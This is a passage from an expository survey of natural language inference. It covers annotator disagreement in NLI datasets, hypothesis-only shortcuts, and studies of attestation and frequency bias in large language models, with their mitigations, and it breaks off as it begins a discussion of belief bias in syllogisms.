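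All five annotators chose the same label for 58% of the pairs in each dataset. In one SNLI pair where they disagreed, the premise is "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis is "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". Three people chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. The gold label is neutral, and matching it adds as much to a model's score as matching a unanimous label.

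Individual SNLI labels matched the gold label 89% of the time. If the other 11% were random slips, all five workers would agree on about 0.89⁵, or 56%, of the pairs, which is close to the actual figure. These totals fit both occasional carelessness spread evenly over the dataset and real differences of opinion about particular pairs. Telling the two apart requires many more judgements of each pair.

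### Disagreement that more votes do not remove

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI, MultiNLI and the second RTE challenge, and showed each pair to 50 people. The raters assumed the premise was true and moved a slider to show how likely the hypothesis was, from definitely false (−50) through neutral (0) to definitely true (50). After the researchers removed unreliable raters and unusable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 judgements each.

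If people differ only through random error, their judgements should cluster around one value in a bell curve. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten judgements of each pair, fitted two models to the rest, and compared how well each predicted the ten. One model had a single bell curve, and the other could combine several. Most pairs had a single peak, but for 20% of them the second model included a second curve with more than a fifth of the total weight. Where the two models differed, the one with several curves usually predicted better, so the extra peaks were not sampling accidents. In one pair, raters disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful, and asking more people would only measure the two groups more precisely.

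The researchers also divided the slider into three equal parts to get a new majority label for each pair. The new label matched the published one for 79% of the SNLI pairs and 71% of the MultiNLI pairs. Some of the mismatches may come from where they divided the slider.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether raters disagree because isolated sentences leave out details, which people fill in differently. They took sentences from Wikipedia and replaced one word in each to make a hypothesis. Some raters saw only the two words, others the two sentences, and others a whole paragraph as the premise. The average variance of the ratings rose with context, from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, raters who saw only the words mostly agreed that "boating" may or may not involve "picnicking". Of those who read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, some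 decided that it ruled out picnicking and others stayed neutral.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people share default interpretations of single words, whereas a paragraph gives them more to reason about, including the writer's intentions. They acknowledge that longer texts are also more tiring to judge. Fatigue should spread the ratings out without producing separate peaks. The evidence for separate peaks increased from words to sentences, but not significantly from sentences to paragraphs, so fatigue could explain the extra variance for paragraphs.

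A photo gives annotators context without giving them more to read. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026), the same five annotators judged 225 SNLI hypotheses twice, first against the caption and later against the photo. All the pairs were originally labeled neutral. With the photo, the annotators disagreed less on 63 pairs and more on 85, with no clear change overall. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 6. For captions, it averaged 5.4 when all five agreed and 4.7 when they split three to two, so people on both sides of a split were fairly sure of their answers.

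Logically tricky words do not explain much of the disagreement either. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) examined 3,113 pairs from ChaosNLI, a collection with 100 labels for each pair. Features such as negation and quantifiers accounted for a few percent of the variation in disagreement. One pair has the premise "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and the hypothesis "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful". It received 25 votes for entailment, 49 for neutral and 26 for contradiction. Those who chose entailment may have taken "can be" as a hint that some offices are not helpful. ChaosNLI contains only pairs on which three of the original five labels agreed, so it can't show how common such splits are.

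### Judging by logic and by common sense

In *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*, Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2022) trace many of these conflicts to two ways of judging. An annotator can be strict, like a judge or a logician, or can answer as a "person on the street" would. They studied SICK, a dataset of about 10,000 simple sentence pairs derived from photo captions. They accepted the published label where logic-based programs supported it and labelled the remaining 3,138 pairs by hand. Three researchers worked on each of these pairs, and each researcher could give a logical label, a common-sense label or both.

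| Premise | Hypothesis | By logic | By common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group of people is on a beach. | A group of people is near the sea. | neutral | entailment |
| A man is cooking a breaded pork chop. | A man is frying a breaded pork chop. | neutral | entailment |
| The man is painting. | The man is drawing. | contradiction | entailment |
| A cupcake is being eaten by a girl. | A woman is eating a cupcake. | entailment | neutral |

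The first two pairs fit the explanation well. Some beaches are on lakes, and one could boil a breaded chop, but most people would not think of either. The other two show that the "logical" label is not always strict entailment. Painting contradicts drawing only if nobody can paint and draw the same picture at once, and a girl counts as a woman only if "woman" means any female person.

The logical and common-sense labels differed for 307 of the 3,138 pairs, which is about 10% of those labelled by hand and 3% of SICK. This difference explains only part of the trouble with the dataset. The new logical labels differed from the published ones on 1,176 of the hand-labelled pairs, and 699 of these changed from neutral to contradiction. The common-sense labels included 713 such changes, so choosing between the two ways of judging would not have prevented most of them. A more likely cause is the problem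 of the two boats. SICK's original annotators were not told that the sentences came from photos, whereas Kalouli and colleagues assumed wherever they could that both sentences described the same people and events.

They also tested the distinction on online workers, using 100 MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI. Ten people labelled each pair twice, once in the role of a judge in court and once in the role of a person on the street. The majority label was the same in both roles for 45 pairs. For another 38, it was neutral for the judge and entailment for the person on the street. In one pair, the premise was that most of the magazine *Slate* would not appear the following week, the last of its "traditional summer weeks off", and the hypothesis was that *Slate* would not be published much this summer. ChaosNLI's annotators, who gave one label each, had chosen entailment 62 times, neutral 31 times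 and contradiction 7 times for this pair.

Workers can evidently make the distinction when asked, although asking for two labels also encourages them to give different ones. The experiment does not show that the 31 people who chose neutral were thinking like judges. Some may have interpreted "much" differently.

### Degrees of likelihood

Some researchers have replaced the three labels with a scale. In *Ordinal Common-sense Inference* (2017), Zhang, Rudinger and colleagues asked workers how likely a hypothesis was to be true during or shortly after the situation in the premise. The workers chose from "very likely", "likely", "plausible", "technically possible" and "impossible". For example, if Sam bought a new clock, it is very likely that the clock runs. If friends go swimming in the ocean, it is impossible that the ocean is carbonated. Three workers rated each pair, and the researchers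 kept the median rating.

The scale separates how likely a hypothesis is from how sure the annotator is of the label. If someone flips a coin, an annotator can be certain that "That flip comes up heads" is plausible but not entailed. When Zhang and colleagues had workers rate SNLI pairs, the workers rated most entailments "very likely", most neutral pairs "plausible", and most contradictions "impossible" or "technically possible".

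However, the scale's top rating is "very likely", so "John lost the raffle" would get the same rating as a strict entailment. In *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) relabelled part of SNLI by asking people for probabilities instead. They found that people gave different probabilities to hypotheses with the same original label.

Probabilities allow finer distinctions but, like the "high probability" definition, do not reflect whether the premise supports the hypothesis. In one of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's practice examples, the premise places a woman on a beach and the hypothesis is that she has brown hair. They told raters to leave the slider in the middle because the premise gives no information about her hair. But a person asked for a probability should consider how common brown hair is, so asking for probabilities encourages annotators to report their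 prior beliefs.

An average rating also hides why people differ. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) points out that a 60–40 split between two labels can arise in two ways. People may agree that the hypothesis is fairly likely but differ on whether that is enough for "entailment", or they may read the sentence differently and each be certain of their answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski proposed scoring models on how well they predict the whole spread of human judgements. This would stop a model from getting full credit for confidence where people are split, but it would not distinguish the two cases.

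### Reasons behind the labels

Annotators' explanations offer some evidence of how they reached their answers. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted explanations for two sets of MultiNLI pairs into eight categories. Six concern the text, such as what a word means or that something isn't mentioned, and two concern knowledge of the world.

In one premise, an author begins with hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency and what would count as evidence for or against them. The hypothesis is that the hunches were not realistic. Eight annotators split evenly between neutral and contradiction. One chose neutral because the text does not say whether the hunches were realistic. Another gave almost the same reason, that the text does not call them *unrealistic*, but chose contradiction. A third chose contradiction because people who plan to write about a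 topic usually know something about it.

Annotators also differed in how they explained their labels. Among four people who labelled many of the same pairs, one relied on inferences from world knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in only 16%. Even when all four agreed on a label, two annotators' explanations fell into different categories 38% of the time in one dataset and 24% in the other. *LiTEx* (2025), which introduced the categories, reports more than one type of explanation for 613 of 1,002 SNLI pairs with a settled label.

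These figures probably overstate how differently people reason, because someone with two good reasons may write down only one. The explanations in *LiTEx* also came from people who were given the label and asked to justify it. Riedler and colleagues avoided that problem by having the same person give the label and explanation together. They compared 850 pairs of explanations, one for the caption and one for the photo. In 157 pairs, the annotator kept the label but changed the reason.

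### Scores against mixed labels

If some labels follow common sense and others follow logic, a model's overall score cannot show which it has learned. Kalouli and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on SICK's original labels. It scored 83.9% against the logical labels for the test set and 84.2% against the common-sense ones. The two sets of labels differ on only 149 of the 4,927 test pairs, so even large differences in accuracy on those pairs hardly affect the total. The next table gives the model's accuracy on the 149 pairs alone.

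| Labels used in training | Accuracy by logic | Accuracy by common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.2% | 48.4% |
| Logical | 49.8% | 38.1% |
| Common-sense | 35.5% | 49.5% |

The model trained on the original labels behaved much like the one trained on common sense. None of the versions did well on these pairs compared with guessing among the three labels, which would be right a third of the time.

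Mixed labels can also reward a model for relying on prior belief. A model that has learned that authors usually know their subject might label the hypothesis about the unrealistic hunches a contradiction without using the premise. In one of the two datasets, it would then agree with three of the four annotators whose labels Hong and colleagues compared, while a logician who answered "neutral" would agree with one. The crowdsourcing instructions do little to discourage such answers, because they direct workers to use what they know about the world but omit NIST's rule that knowledge alone is not enough. A worker who labels "Rosa likes Paris" as entailing "Paris is in France" could fairly defend the label by saying that the hypothesis is definitely correct.

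### Whether clearer instructions would help

Annotators might agree if researchers told them exactly how to judge. Kalouli, Buis and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference* with 12 graduate students in computer science and linguistics. They taught the students a detailed definition of the task, with examples, and told them to treat the premise as a photo caption and assume that both sentences described the same people and events. Three students judged each of 224 SICK pairs in both directions and explained their answers.

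The students' labels differed from the published ones in 17% of cases. This suggests that training and instructions matter, although the students also had more time than paid online workers. But the students agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and some ignored the instructions. For example, they labelled a man riding a water toy as contradicting two sumo wrestlers fighting, although the guidelines implied that such unrelated scenes were neutral.

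Other disagreements were about what words mean. All 12 students accepted that a sprinting dog is running, but when asked whether a running dog is sprinting, a quarter said entailment and the rest neutral. For "A man is talking on the phone" and "A man is making a phone call", three students gave three different labels. One thought talking implies a call, another thought the man may not have started the call, and the third thought making a call rules out talking on the phone. Agreement was 60% on pairs with such loosely defined terms and 77% on the others.

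The researchers acknowledge that guidelines could settle some of these cases, by telling annotators to be strict or lenient or by giving them a dictionary, but they doubt that any guidelines could settle them all. Their later work on SICK supports both points. They wrote rules for 15 kinds of difficulty and discussed practice examples at length, but agreement on their logical labels for the hand-labelled pairs was only 0.635 (Fleiss's kappa). Those were the hardest pairs in the dataset, and kappa for all of SICK was 0.835.

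Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also object that strict guidelines would make the task less natural. This is a good objection if the aim is to predict what ordinary readers will conclude, but a test of logical inference does not need to be natural. Collecting a separate label for each aim would serve both, and Kalouli and colleagues estimate that this takes about one and a half times as long as collecting one label. However, people's beliefs about the conclusion can influence them even when they are told to judge by logic.

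## How models answer from memory of the hypothesis

A model can match annotators' labels without reading the premise if the hypothesis alone indicates the label. In 2018, researchers began to measure how often this works using hypothesis-only baselines, which are classifiers given only the hypothesis. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues trained them on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). On SNLI, the classifier chose the right label for 69.0% of the test pairs, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, it scored about 55%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

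The clues come largely from the people who wrote the hypotheses. A worker who needs a false sentence about a photo of people doing something can write that they are asleep. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, found that in part of SNLI, 84% of the hypotheses containing "sleeping" were contradictions, as were 93% of those containing "Nobody". Workers who needed a sentence that might be true often added a detail that the caption left open, and 85% of the hypotheses containing "tall" were neutral. SICK doesn't have this problem, probably because its builders derived the sentences from existing captions by rule. Tsuchiya, in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, found that a classifier that only counted words scored 63.3% on SNLI, but on SICK it did no better than always guessing the most common label.

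These baselines show that the labels can be guessed from the hypothesis, but not that a system given both sentences does so. Tsuchiya therefore tested two neural networks trained on complete SNLI pairs. One scored 87.8% on the test pairs that his word-counting classifier had got right and 57.8% on the rest. When he blanked out every word of the premises, it scored 66.0% on the first group and 33.7% on the second, which is about chance. The network had learned the clues in the hypothesis, but it had also learned to use the premise, since its accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points in both groups without it.

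*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) describes a similar test of RoBERTa that replaced every premise with "Something is happening". RoBERTa recovered the original label 23.3 percentage points more often when the hypothesis contained known clues than when it did not.

Replacing the human writers with language models makes the problem worse. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, and trained a hypothesis-only classifier on the results. It scored between 86% and 96% on the models' hypotheses, compared with 72% on SNLI. Given a premise about two women hiking in the wilderness, GPT-4 wrote "Two women are swimming in a pool" as the contradiction. It used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training pairs. In a sample of 300 pairs, though, the researchers agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7%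 of SNLI's. A dataset can therefore have accurate labels and still be a poor test of whether a system reads the premise.

### Wording clues and remembered facts

Using these clues requires no knowledge of the world. Background knowledge can't establish whether an unnamed man is asleep, so a classifier that connects "sleeping" with "contradiction" has learned a habit of SNLI's writers. Poliak and colleagues thought that using background knowledge to label a hypothesis might be justifiable as part of language understanding, though not in the spirit of the task. They found it harder to defend a system that had learned statistical irregularities in a dataset.

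A hypothesis-only score can reflect both the wording of the hypotheses and associations that the classifier learned from other text. SciTail, for example, has hypotheses made from science questions, such as "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes". A hypothesis-only classifier scored 66.6% on it, against 60.0% for the most common label, but the score does not show whether the gain came from the wording or from learned associations between scientific terms.

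Memory is much more important in large language models, because they have learned a great many facts before they are given an inference question. Researchers can study its effect by separately asking a model that has not been trained on the dataset's labels whether each hypothesis is true. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) did this with LLaMA-65B from Meta, GPT-3.5 from OpenAI and PaLM-540B from Google in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, which introduced the term "attestation bias".

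### Replacing the premise

Most of their experiments used Levy/Holt, a dataset in which the premise and hypothesis contain the same two names and differ only in the predicate, the phrase that relates the names. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice". The researchers used 1,784 particularly demanding test pairs, in which one sentence entails the other but not the reverse. In half of them, the premise entails the hypothesis. Before each question, the models saw four worked examples with explanations. They then chose between entailment, neutral and contradiction, and the researchers counted the last two as "no entailment".

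In a separate query, they gave the model only the hypothesis and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. They called the hypothesis "attested" if the model answered "true". The label relies on the model's answer because nobody outside the companies that trained the models could search the training text for the hypothesis.

GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" for 77.6% of the pairs with attested hypotheses and 63.6% of the others. This difference could arise even if the model did not answer from memory. Many of the premises are true, and true premises entail only true hypotheses, so the attested hypotheses might follow from their premises more often.

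To remove this possibility, McKenna and colleagues replaced the predicate of each premise with a random one that suited the same kinds of names. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but the altered premise, "George Bush resided in Texas", does not. The hypothesis is as familiar as before, but a model that relies on the premise should now almost never answer "entailment".

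GPT-3.5 gave that wrong answer for 41.3% of the attested hypotheses, which it already classified as true, and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. Only GPT-3.5 had received further training to follow instructions, so the researchers traced the effect to pre-training, which all three models shared.

The researchers checked the random premises by hand and found that 9.6% entailed the hypothesis by accident, 86.6% did not entail it, and 3.8% were unclear. If the accidental entailments were spread evenly, they would raise both of GPT-3.5's percentages by the same amount and could not produce the gap. They could explain part of it if they were concentrated among attested hypotheses. This is possible because a very general hypothesis, such as one that places a city in a country, is both easy to entail and likely to be a familiar fact.

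The abstract's claim that models make these mistakes "regardless of the premise" is too strong. For the same attested hypotheses, replacing the premise reduced GPT-3.5's "entailment" answers from 77.6% to 41.3%, so its answers depended on the premise as well as on whether it already classed the hypothesis as true. The remaining "entailment" answers are errors under NIST's rule against relying on knowledge alone, but many would be correct if entailment required only that the hypothesis be very likely given the premise.

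### Replacing the names

In the next experiment, the researchers kept the predicates and changed the names. "India exports tons of rice" still entails "India exports rice" if another exporter and product replace India and rice, so the entailment labels stay the same. But the model can no longer match the hypothesis to a memorised fact about India. The researchers replaced each name first with the type of thing it refers to, then with a real name from the rarest 5% in a large collection of news, and finally with one from the most common 5%.

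The table gives each model's recall, the percentage of true entailments that it labelled "entailment".

| Names used | Example premise | LLaMA | GPT-3.5 | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | India exports tons of rice | 68.4 | 92.3 | 76.2 |
| Type labels | location X exports tons of food Y | 66.9 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
| Rare | Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies | 63.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
| Common | Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith | 53.7 | 55.3 | 52.4 |

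GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the entailments with the original names but only 55.3% when common names replaced them, although the inference was the same. McKenna and colleagues conclude that the model uses names to retrieve information from its memory.

The fall in recall makes the loss of ability look larger than it was. Precision, the percentage of "entailment" answers that were correct, rose from 62.4 to 68.8 when the names changed. Since half of the pairs are entailments, these figures imply that GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" for about 74% of pairs with the original names and 40% with the common ones. Its overall accuracy fell only from about 68% to 65%. With the original names, it answered "entailment" too readily, which produced many correct answers but also many wrong ones. This pattern fits attestation bias well.

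All three models had lower recall with common names than with rare ones. The researchers infer that the more training text a model has seen about something, the worse it becomes at drawing new inferences about it. A narrower explanation is that the new sentence conflicts with what the model has learned about Helsinki. Helsinki is not known for growing apples, so the hypothesis that it exports them seems false, whereas few texts mention what Sloterdijk exports. Under either explanation, what the model has learned about the hypothesis affects its judgement of whether the hypothesis follows.

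### When memory and the label disagree

McKenna and colleagues also measured how much this affects test scores. They divided the pairs by whether the model's belief about the hypothesis would lead it to the correct label. For example, "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", which is also a familiar fact, so answering from memory gives the correct label. If the sentences are swapped, the hypothesis "Google bought YouTube" is still a familiar fact, but answering from memory gives the wrong label because a company can come to own another without buying it.

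Their score depends on the model's confidence. If the model chose "entailment" with probability *s*, they gave the pair a value of 0.5 + 0.5*s*, and if it chose another answer with probability *s*, they gave it 0.5 − 0.5*s*. They measured how well these values separated entailments from the other pairs across all cut-off points, and rescaled the result so that guessing scores 0 and perfect separation scores 100.

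| Model and dataset | Original names: agree | Original names: disagree | Type labels: agree | Type labels: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Levy/Holt | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5, Levy/Holt | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM, Levy/Holt | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |
| LLaMA, RTE-1 | 62.1 | 37.4 | 59.2 | 30.4 |
| GPT-3.5, RTE-1 | 84.6 | 47.5 | 80.1 | 56.4 |
| PaLM, RTE-1 | 87.1 | 83.4 | 78.1 | 84.4 |

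On Levy/Holt, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where answering from memory would give the right label and 10.8 on pairs where it would give the wrong one. The second group contained 837 of the 1,784 pairs.

Memory of particular facts cannot explain this whole difference, so the second group must also be harder for some other reason. When type labels replaced the names, GPT-3.5 still scored 48 points lower on the second group, even though it had almost nothing left to recognise and labelled only two of the hypotheses in that form as true. The researchers also divided the pairs by a majority vote of the three models, in case each model's answers about truth were peculiar to it. The difference for GPT-3.5 then fell from 74 points to 47, while the differences for LLaMA and PaLM grew slightly.

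PaLM's results on RTE-1, the dataset from the first RTE challenge, are the clearest evidence against a general claim that language models answer from memory. Its score fell by less than four points where memory and the label disagreed. Its recall on the dataset was 84.0% with the original names, 82.5% with rare names and 82.0% with common ones, though it fell to 71.5% when type labels replaced the names. RTE-1's sentences are longer and more varied than those in Levy/Holt, so they may give a strong model more information to use. But GPT-3.5 lost 37 points on the same dataset, so the kind of text cannot be the only factor.

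Even on Levy/Holt, PaLM scored 46.6 when its memory had pointed to the wrong label and the names were removed. McKenna and colleagues acknowledge that some performance remains after their controls, and suggest that it may come from undiscovered biases or from a general ability to draw inferences.

### Common and rare predicates

A model with a frequency bias, which does not depend on names, tends to answer "entailment" when the predicate of the hypothesis is more common in ordinary text than the predicate of the premise. This rule often works because general words tend to be more common than specific ones, and entailments often run from the specific to the general. For example, "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol", and "contains" is the more common expression. If the sentences are swapped, the entailment fails and the rule correctly gives "no entailment".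 The rule fails when the more general word is the rarer one. "Rosa ate the apple" entails "Rosa ingested the apple", but "ate" is far more common than "ingested".

McKenna and colleagues estimated how common each predicate was from books published between 1950 and 2019. They discarded pairs whose two predicates were about equally common, which made up a third of the total. They then combined random premises with type labels, so that there was no entailment to find and no fact to recall. When the hypothesis had the more common predicate, LLaMA was 1.6 times as likely to answer "entailment", GPT-3.5 was 1.8 times as likely, and PaLM was 2.0 times as likely. A few of these answers may have been right, since a common, general predicate is more likely than a rare one to follow from a random premise by chance.

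Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, tested the explanation on pairs of verbs from WordNet, such as "whisper" and "talk". The more general verbs were on average about three times as common as the specific ones. They then divided Levy/Holt into pairs where the frequency rule gives the right label and pairs where it gives the wrong one. Llama-3-70B scored 84.3 on the first group and 70.6 on the second, on a scale where guessing scores about 50. Three smaller models scored between 8 and 12 points lower on the second group than on the first.

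These results do not show that the models compare frequencies. A model that had learned which verbs are more general would do equally well on most of the first group, and the second group may contain less typical entailments that are harder for anyone. The random-premise experiment is better evidence, because the rule is nearly always wrong there.

### Whether the models misread the question

Perhaps the models could judge entailment but answered a different question from the one the researchers intended. A model that answered "Is the hypothesis true?" would also give more "entailment" answers for attested hypotheses. The wording might have encouraged this. In the random-premise experiment on Levy/Holt, each question began with a sentence of the form "If George Bush resided in Texas, then George Bush is a politician from Texas". Read as a material implication, that sentence is true whenever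 its second half is true.

The prompt gave some guidance against this reading, since one of its four worked examples had a true hypothesis that was not entailed. The example was "If Google owns Youtube, then Google bought Youtube", with the answer "neutral" and the explanation that owning does not imply buying.

McKenna and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by adding an instruction to GPT-3.5's prompt that described the statements as hypothetical and ended with "Ignore the veracity of these statements". If the model had only misunderstood the task, the instruction should have helped a good deal.

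| GPT-3.5 | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| False "entailment", attested hypotheses | 41.3% | 39.0% |
| False "entailment", other hypotheses | 18.8% | 17.6% |
| Recall, original names | 92.3% | 90.8% |
| Recall, common names | 55.3% | 58.1% |

The model became slightly more cautious about every hypothesis, but false answers were still 2.2 times as likely for attested ones. Replacing the original names with common ones still lowered recall by 33 points, compared with 37 before.

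GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" for only 41.3% of the hypotheses it had just called true. If it had misread every question as asking whether the hypothesis was true, it would have done so for nearly all of them. It could still have misread some of the questions, which would be much harder to distinguish from attestation bias because both would produce the same answers. The test with an instruction to ignore veracity is only moderate evidence against this, because the researchers tried one wording on one model, and a model that does not reliably understand entailment may not understand that instruction either.

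### A company rulebook

McKenna and colleagues warn that attestation bias could cause trouble when a company uses a language model to answer questions from a private document, such as a legal text or a staff rulebook. A typical system puts the relevant passage in the prompt and asks the model to answer from it. The passage serves as the premise and a possible answer as the hypothesis, so the system should give the answer only if the passage entails it.

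Suppose newspapers once reported that a large retailer gave its staff 20 weeks of parental leave. Its current rulebook states that parents may take leave, but a separate contract sets the length. If an employee asks whether she will get 20 weeks, the correct reply is that the rulebook does not give the length. A model that remembers the news reports may answer "yes" and present this as company policy. If the retailer has since cut the leave to 12 weeks, she will plan for eight more weeks than she can take.

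If the leave is still 20 weeks, the answer is true but the rulebook does not support it. The company would probably not notice, because checking the answer against its actual policy would reveal no mistake. The model might give a wrong answer only after the policy changes. McKenna and colleagues add that neither users nor developers can easily find out what is in the training text, so nobody has a list of the questions at risk.

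The company could test for this by asking the same question with its name replaced by an invented one. If the "yes" disappears, the model had been relying on memorised information about the retailer. If the answer is still "yes", the model may be relying on similar rulebooks in its training data. The experiments give less support for this second risk, because their attested hypotheses were mostly about particular named things and the models gave fewer false "entailment" answers overall when type labels replaced the names. The risk is therefore probably greatest for a well-known organisation whose old policies are widely available.

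Telling the model to use no outside knowledge would be a poor solution. If the rulebook grants a day off on every public holiday and someone asks about New Year's Day, the model has to know that New Year's Day is a public holiday. An employee would reasonably expect the system to know this kind of linking fact.

### True premises and false ones

In *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) use a model's bias toward answering from memory to improve its inferences. They have a language model turn the premise into several alternatives that it judges to be true, ask the inference question about each one, and combine the answers.

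A constructed example shows why this can work. To test whether being governor of a state entails being a politician, one can ask a model about several real governors. Each premise is true, so if the entailment holds, each hypothesis must also be true, and a model that answers from memory will say "yes" every time. To test whether living in Texas entails being a politician from Texas, one can ask about several people known to have lived there. Many of them are not politicians, so the same model will often say "no", and these counterexamples show that the entailment does not hold.

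The method depends on such counterexamples existing. Every president of the United States so far has been a man, so real examples would suggest that "X was president of the United States" entails "X was a man". It does not, because strict entailment also covers situations that have never occurred, such as a woman becoming president. The method also leaves the predicates unchanged, so it does not protect against frequency bias, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it can strengthen that bias.

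Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, instead trained models on pairs where memory doesn't help. They automatically extracted related predicates from news articles and filled them with random names. One resulting premise, "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London", entails "Steve Jobs died in London", though both sentences are false. The training set had 5,500 entailments and 5,500 other pairs.

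They also repeated the random-premise test on four newer models. Their measure is the difference between two percentages:

P("entailment" | hypothesis attested) − P("entailment" | hypothesis not attested)

A model with no attestation bias would score 0. The second column of results comes from prompts whose worked examples analyse the premise, then the hypothesis, then the relation between them.

| Model | Original | With step-by-step examples | After training |
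|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.0 | 15.1 | 7.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.0 | 22.6 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 19.2 | 16.0 | 8.3 |

GPT-3.5's figures from 2023 give a gap of 22.5 points, so these models were no better as a group, although the comparison is rough because the two studies chose their cut-off points differently. Step-by-step examples narrowed the gap for all four models, which suggests that making the task explicit helps more than GPT-3.5's results implied. But the examples also made the answers less accurate. With common replacement names, Llama-3-8B's score fell from 59.1 to 55.0, and guessing scores about 50. Training on the false pairs narrowed the gap further and raised the same score to 71.0.

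Cheng, Wang and Steedman found that models trained on the same kind of data relied more on frequency, a drawback that the random-premise test does not measure. Llama-3-8B's score on pairs that fit the frequency rule rose from 74.0 to 85.2, while its score on pairs that break the rule hardly changed, from 61.7 to 62.5. Much of the improvement may therefore come from using this second shortcut more consistently, although it may also reflect better knowledge of which verbs are more general.

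### Evidence from newer models

The March 2025 repeat of the random-premise test used models far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so the sizes of their gaps are not a good guide to how a current model would do.

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues tested models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families on a different kind of task, with web search switched off. Each question described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. Their illustration is a physicist who did important work but did not come up with special relativity, and the options are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model may choose Einstein despite the "not" because he is so strongly associated with relativity.

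When the models had to answer with only a name, their error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across 2,925 questions and eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. In many cases the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately, so it had the knowledge but failed to apply it.

In a second set of 500 questions, a familiar association competed with an everyday constraint. For example, a person who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away might ask whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because people usually walk such short distances, but the car has to get there too. Gemini made errors on 3.6% of the 500 questions, GPT on 8.8%, Claude on 16.2% and DeepSeek on 36.4%.

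Hu and colleagues explain these errors with a mathematical model in which the more frequent of two competing associations in the training text determines the answer. The derivation assumes that the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two associations, which comes close to assuming the result. The error rates do not depend on that argument, and they show that strong associations could still override the text of a prompt in some 2026 models, though the better models largely avoided this.

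The results cannot replace a new random-premise test. A model needs outside knowledge to identify a scientist, but in Levy/Holt it can reach the right label from the meanings of the predicates alone. Each of Hu and colleagues' questions also has a correct answer that the prompt supports, so the questions do not test whether a model will label a familiar fact as unsupported by a text, which the rulebook system would have to do.

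## When belief and logic point in different directions

To separate inference from memory, an experimenter needs arguments with indisputable labels. The random premises in the last section did not quite provide them, because some entailed the hypothesis by accident. Psychologists use syllogisms, which have two premises and a conclusion that relate three categories through words such as "all", "no" and "some". A syllogism is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Validity depends only on the form, so an experimenter can keep the form and choose nouns that make the conclusion believable or absurd. Belief bias, also called a content effect, is the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is. It is closely related to attestation bias, but the tests for it also include conclusions that the reader believes are false.

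### Four syllogisms and a nonsense version

The meaningful syllogisms in this table come from *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026). The nonsense versions use invented words from the same study.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. | All blargs are zimons. Glorps are blargs. So glorps are zimons. |
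| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. | All blargs are zimons. Glorps are zimons. So glorps are blargs. |

Someone who ignores the premises and accepts every believable conclusion will be right about the robins and the mice but wrong about the whales and the roses. The conclusion about whales follows even though one premise is false, as in the green cheese example. The conclusion about roses is true, but the premises do not establish it, just as "Rosa likes Paris" does not establish where Paris is. Replacing the nouns exposes the fault, since the same form of argument leads to the conclusion that mice are insects.

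Nobody has beliefs about glorps, so the nonsense versions provide a baseline. If a reader does better with robins than with glorps, belief probably helped, and if she does worse with whales, belief probably interfered.

### Belief bias in people

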